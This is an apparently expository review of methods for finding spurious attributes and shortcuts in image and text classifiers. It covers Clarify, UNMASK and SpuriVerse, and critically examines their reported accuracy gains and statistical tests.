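Nobody gives these models a word count. One model receives a transcript and another receives the sound recording, and both pick up length from the input as a whole. That rules out methods that delete an input or penalize the model's sensitivity to it. Gao and colleagues instead compute the word count outside the model and train the model to minimize

−ρ(ŷ, y) + λ ρ(ŷ, z).

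The first term rewards agreement with the human scores, and the second penalizes agreement with the word count. The user chooses λ, and the experiments used values from 0 to 0.30. A moderate λ reduces the model's reliance on length to the human level. A larger λ reduces it further, which makes cheating harder but also reduces accuracy somewhat. For the audio model, speaking time replaced word count.

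Length is easy to name and a short program can measure it, so the knowledge needed to write the prompt is available. But the goal of a group prompt is wrong for this problem, because if it worked perfectly, the named attribute would stop affecting the answer. Group prompts have no setting comparable to λ that would leave the attribute with some influence.

### From a suspicion to labels

The chest-drain study by Setlur and colleagues shows that a model can do much of the labelling once someone suspects an attribute. These X-rays had no public labels for drains, even for a validation set, so GPT-4V had to work from a written description. The prompt included several names for the tube, where it enters the chest, and which way it points when draining air and when draining fluid. GPT-4V had to describe any tubes it saw before answering yes or no.

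With these labels, they divided the X-rays into four groups by whether the patient had a collapsed lung and whether there was a drain. An ordinary classifier, trained on features from a medical variant of CLIP, averaged 76.10% but scored only 51.79% on the worst group, a gap that a user without the labels would not have seen.

It is unclear how much of this 24-point gap comes from the drain. Setlur and colleagues expect the labels to be noisy, and they had no true labels for comparison. Even random labels could produce a gap. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of the healthy lungs and 60% of the collapsed ones. If GPT-4V had assigned "drain" by coin toss, both groups of collapsed lungs would still score around 60%, well below the average. Comparing X-rays with and without a drain within each class could rule this out, but the paper reports only the average and worst-group scores. The same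 concern applies to the improvement from their training method, since balancing the four groups also balances the two classes.

People already suspected that drains were the problem and told GPT-4V what a drain looks like, so GPT-4V did not discover the problem itself. Setlur and colleagues list this among their limitations and leave automatic discovery to future work.

### Asking people to look at the mistakes

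Clarify helps a user form that first suspicion. It shows the user held-out images from one class, separated into correctly classified and misclassified ones. The user completes the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ____ in it". A score between 0 and 1 measures how well the phrase separates the mistakes from the correct answers, and the user can try again.

Lee and colleagues tested it with 26 people, who spent an average of 2.7 minutes on each dataset. For Waterbirds, many of their phrases described the scenery, such as "forest", "trees" and "greenery". Others were less useful, such as "beak", "wings" and "been generated by ai".

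Given a phrase, the system splits the training images of the class by their similarity to it, then retrains the last layer to do well on both parts. With ResNet-50, worst-group accuracy rose from 63.4% with ordinary training to an average of 69.8% on Waterbirds, and from 31.1% to 83.7% on CelebA. However, these averages use each participant's best phrase, which Lee and colleagues selected by worst-group accuracy, and that selection requires knowing the groups.

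Only four of the 26 phrases selected for CelebA mention men, although blond men are usually the worst-performing group. Two more are "short hair", which would pick out many of the same people, but the list also includes "glasses", "smiles" and "pink". If splits based on these words also helped, part of the gain did not come from finding the right attribute. Balancing the two classes, without using any phrase, raised worst-group accuracy to 65.8%. When the system chose phrases by its own separation score instead, about half were "men" or "males". That score does not need group labels, so it may be the better guide for someone who wants to know what is wrong with a model.

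Lee and colleagues then used the tool themselves on ImageNet and found 31 problems. For instance, their classifier missed sliding doors on cars and had trouble with partridges in tall grass. Retraining raised average accuracy on the difficult images from 21.1% to 28.7% and lowered overall accuracy by 0.2 points. Some of the 31 problems are kinds of object that the classifier overlooked, such as "tea cup" for the class "cup" and "black minivan" for "minivan", rather than spurious attributes in the usual sense.

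Phrases from Clarify are the easiest to turn into group prompts, because the user has already seen how CLIP responds to them. The user still has to supply the other value of the attribute, such as "water" to pair with "forest". On ImageNet, each problem is also specific to one class, so "a sliding door on a car" is worth adding, but prompts that put each of the other 999 classes on a car would be of little use.

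Automatic tools for the same job produce some odd results. Lee and colleagues found that the top keywords from Bias-to-Text, which extracts keywords from a classifier's mistakes, often described the class itself, such as "goat" for bighorn sheep. They also cite a report that another tool, DOMINO, suggested "mammoth" for a bird classifier. The images that matched the Bias-to-Text keywords were easier than those that matched the phrases from Clarify, their own method. Accuracy before retraining was 45.2% on the first group and 21.1% on the second. But they ran this comparison on classes where they had already found a problem, which favours Clarify.

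### Searching automatically and testing the result

For text classifiers, *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the whole search. A language model reads unlabelled training examples and proposes superficial patterns, each with a short piece of code that checks whether a text contains it. UNMASK then uses statistical tests to keep the patterns associated with a label, and repeats the tests on separate data. On MNLI, the language model proposed 625 patterns. Removing duplicates and faulty code left 172, of which Ravuru and Srivastava selected ten.

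A classifier may not use a correlation that exists in the data, so the researchers also test whether it does. A language model edits a text to remove the pattern while keeping its meaning, and a second model checks the edit. If the classifier's probability for the associated label drops reliably, they count the pattern as a shortcut. For example, removing word overlap between two sentences lowered BERT's probability for "the second sentence follows from the first" by 15 points.

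Nine of the ten patterns passed this test on BERT, and six passed on RoBERTa, a later model of the same kind. The pattern of "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second failed on both models, although it had the strongest statistical link to a label and would have ranked first in a search based only on correlations.

Another limitation is that the test can show that a classifier uses a pattern, but not that it shouldn't. On film reviews, Ravuru and Srivastava found patterns such as strongly negative adjectives, and the test rejected all of them (five on one dataset and eight on another). They consider this the right result, because such words express the opinion that the classifier has to detect. On CivilComments, however, the test accepted all ten patterns, including insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Removing insults had the largest effect, lowering BERT's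 probability for "toxic" by 66.8 points. (The edits often removed several patterns together, so this is an upper limit on the effect of insults alone.) But an insult is a good reason to call a comment toxic, so a person who understands the task still has to judge which patterns the classifier shouldn't use.

Without seeing any demographic labels, the search recovered six of the eight identities that annotators had marked in CivilComments, but it missed "male" and "female". It can also find only attributes that a short program can detect in a text. This rules out topic and style, and presumably image backgrounds, such as a lake behind a bird.

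Each pattern comes with a plain description, so a user could write an ignore instruction such as "do not rely on negation words." Group prompts are a worse fit, because it is hard to imagine a useful label text that names an overlap of more than 50% between two sentences.

### Starting from a model's own errors

Yang and colleagues did not set out to fix a classifier, but the way they built SpuriVerse also provides a method of discovery. The wrong answers they started from came out of 55,911 questions. GPT-4o first judged which of its errors a spurious feature could explain, and human annotators then reviewed its explanations:

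| Stage | Questions left | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o answers wrongly | 11,225 | 20.1% |
| GPT-4o blames a spurious feature | 1,717 | 15.3% |
| Human annotators agree | 194 | 11.3% |
| Generated images confirm it | 124 | 63.9% |

The annotators could also correct the feature GPT-4o proposed, so some of the 194 accepted explanations were wrong as GPT-4o first gave them. Nobody seems to have checked the 9,508 errors that GPT-4o did not attribute to a spurious feature, so the number that were caused by one is unknown.

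The last stage is a fairly weak test, because a feature passes if just one of three models shows a drop of 30 points, which is only three of the ten generated images. A model that answers correctly half the time regardless of the feature will show such a drop by chance about 13% of the time, and at least one of three independent models will do so about 35% of the time. The real rate is probably lower, because the three models are not independent and each tends to give similar images the same answer. Still, some of the 124 features may be false positives.

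Most of the spurious attributes found are easy to describe, such as an umbrella that suggests rain. But each applies to only one question, so the output is closer to 124 separate prompts than to a list of attributes for a whole dataset.

| | Clarify | UNMASK | SpuriVerse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what proposes the attribute | a person | a language model | GPT-4o, with human corrections |
| Typical find | "forest", "men" | negation words, word overlap | an umbrella |
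| Doubtful finds | "smiles", "wings" | insults in toxic comments | 1,523 of GPT-4o's 1,717 explanations |
| Use in group prompts | direct, once the user adds the opposite value | rare, better as an instruction | possible for one question at a time |

### Can a language model guess the attribute?

Asking a language model what might mislead the classifier, as RoboShot does, takes seconds. If the answers were reliable, the user would need to know almost nothing beforehand.

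In SpuriVerse, people accepted only 11.3% of GPT-4o's explanations, and 7.2% passed the test with generated images. This task was harder than naming what might mislead a bird classifier in general, because GPT-4o had to explain individual mistakes on pictures it had already misread, and many of those mistakes probably had nothing to do with a spurious feature. ChatGPT did well on the easier task for Waterbirds, though it may have known the dataset.

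Ravuru and Srivastava made a more direct comparison. They retrained BERT on CivilComments with groups based on different lists of patterns, using the same retraining method each time. Worst-group accuracy was 59.0% with no list, 65.1% with a language model's unchecked guesses and 71.8% with the patterns that had passed their tests. The unchecked guesses therefore gave a little under half the gain from the tested patterns. Their results also varied more, with a standard deviation of 4.2 points over three runs, compared with 1.9 for the tested patterns. With a different retraining method, though, a plain list of words that often appear in toxic comments beat the tested patterns by 3.4 points.

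GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models would probably guess better, but some of what the user needs to know isn't in the task description. BERT and RoBERTa were trained on the same MNLI data, yet BERT used three shortcuts that RoBERTa did not. General knowledge about language wouldn't reveal this difference, so the user would have to test both models.

Wrong guesses are also a particular problem for group prompts, because each two-valued attribute doubles the number of prompts. If only one guess in nine were right, as in SpuriVerse, a user would need about nine guesses to expect one real attribute. With two classes, nine such attributes produce 2 × 2⁹ = 1,024 prompts, most of which vary attributes that do not matter. An ignore instruction could name all nine in one sentence. The user could shorten the list by first testing each guess on labelled images, but the main advantage of group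 prompts is that they need no labels.
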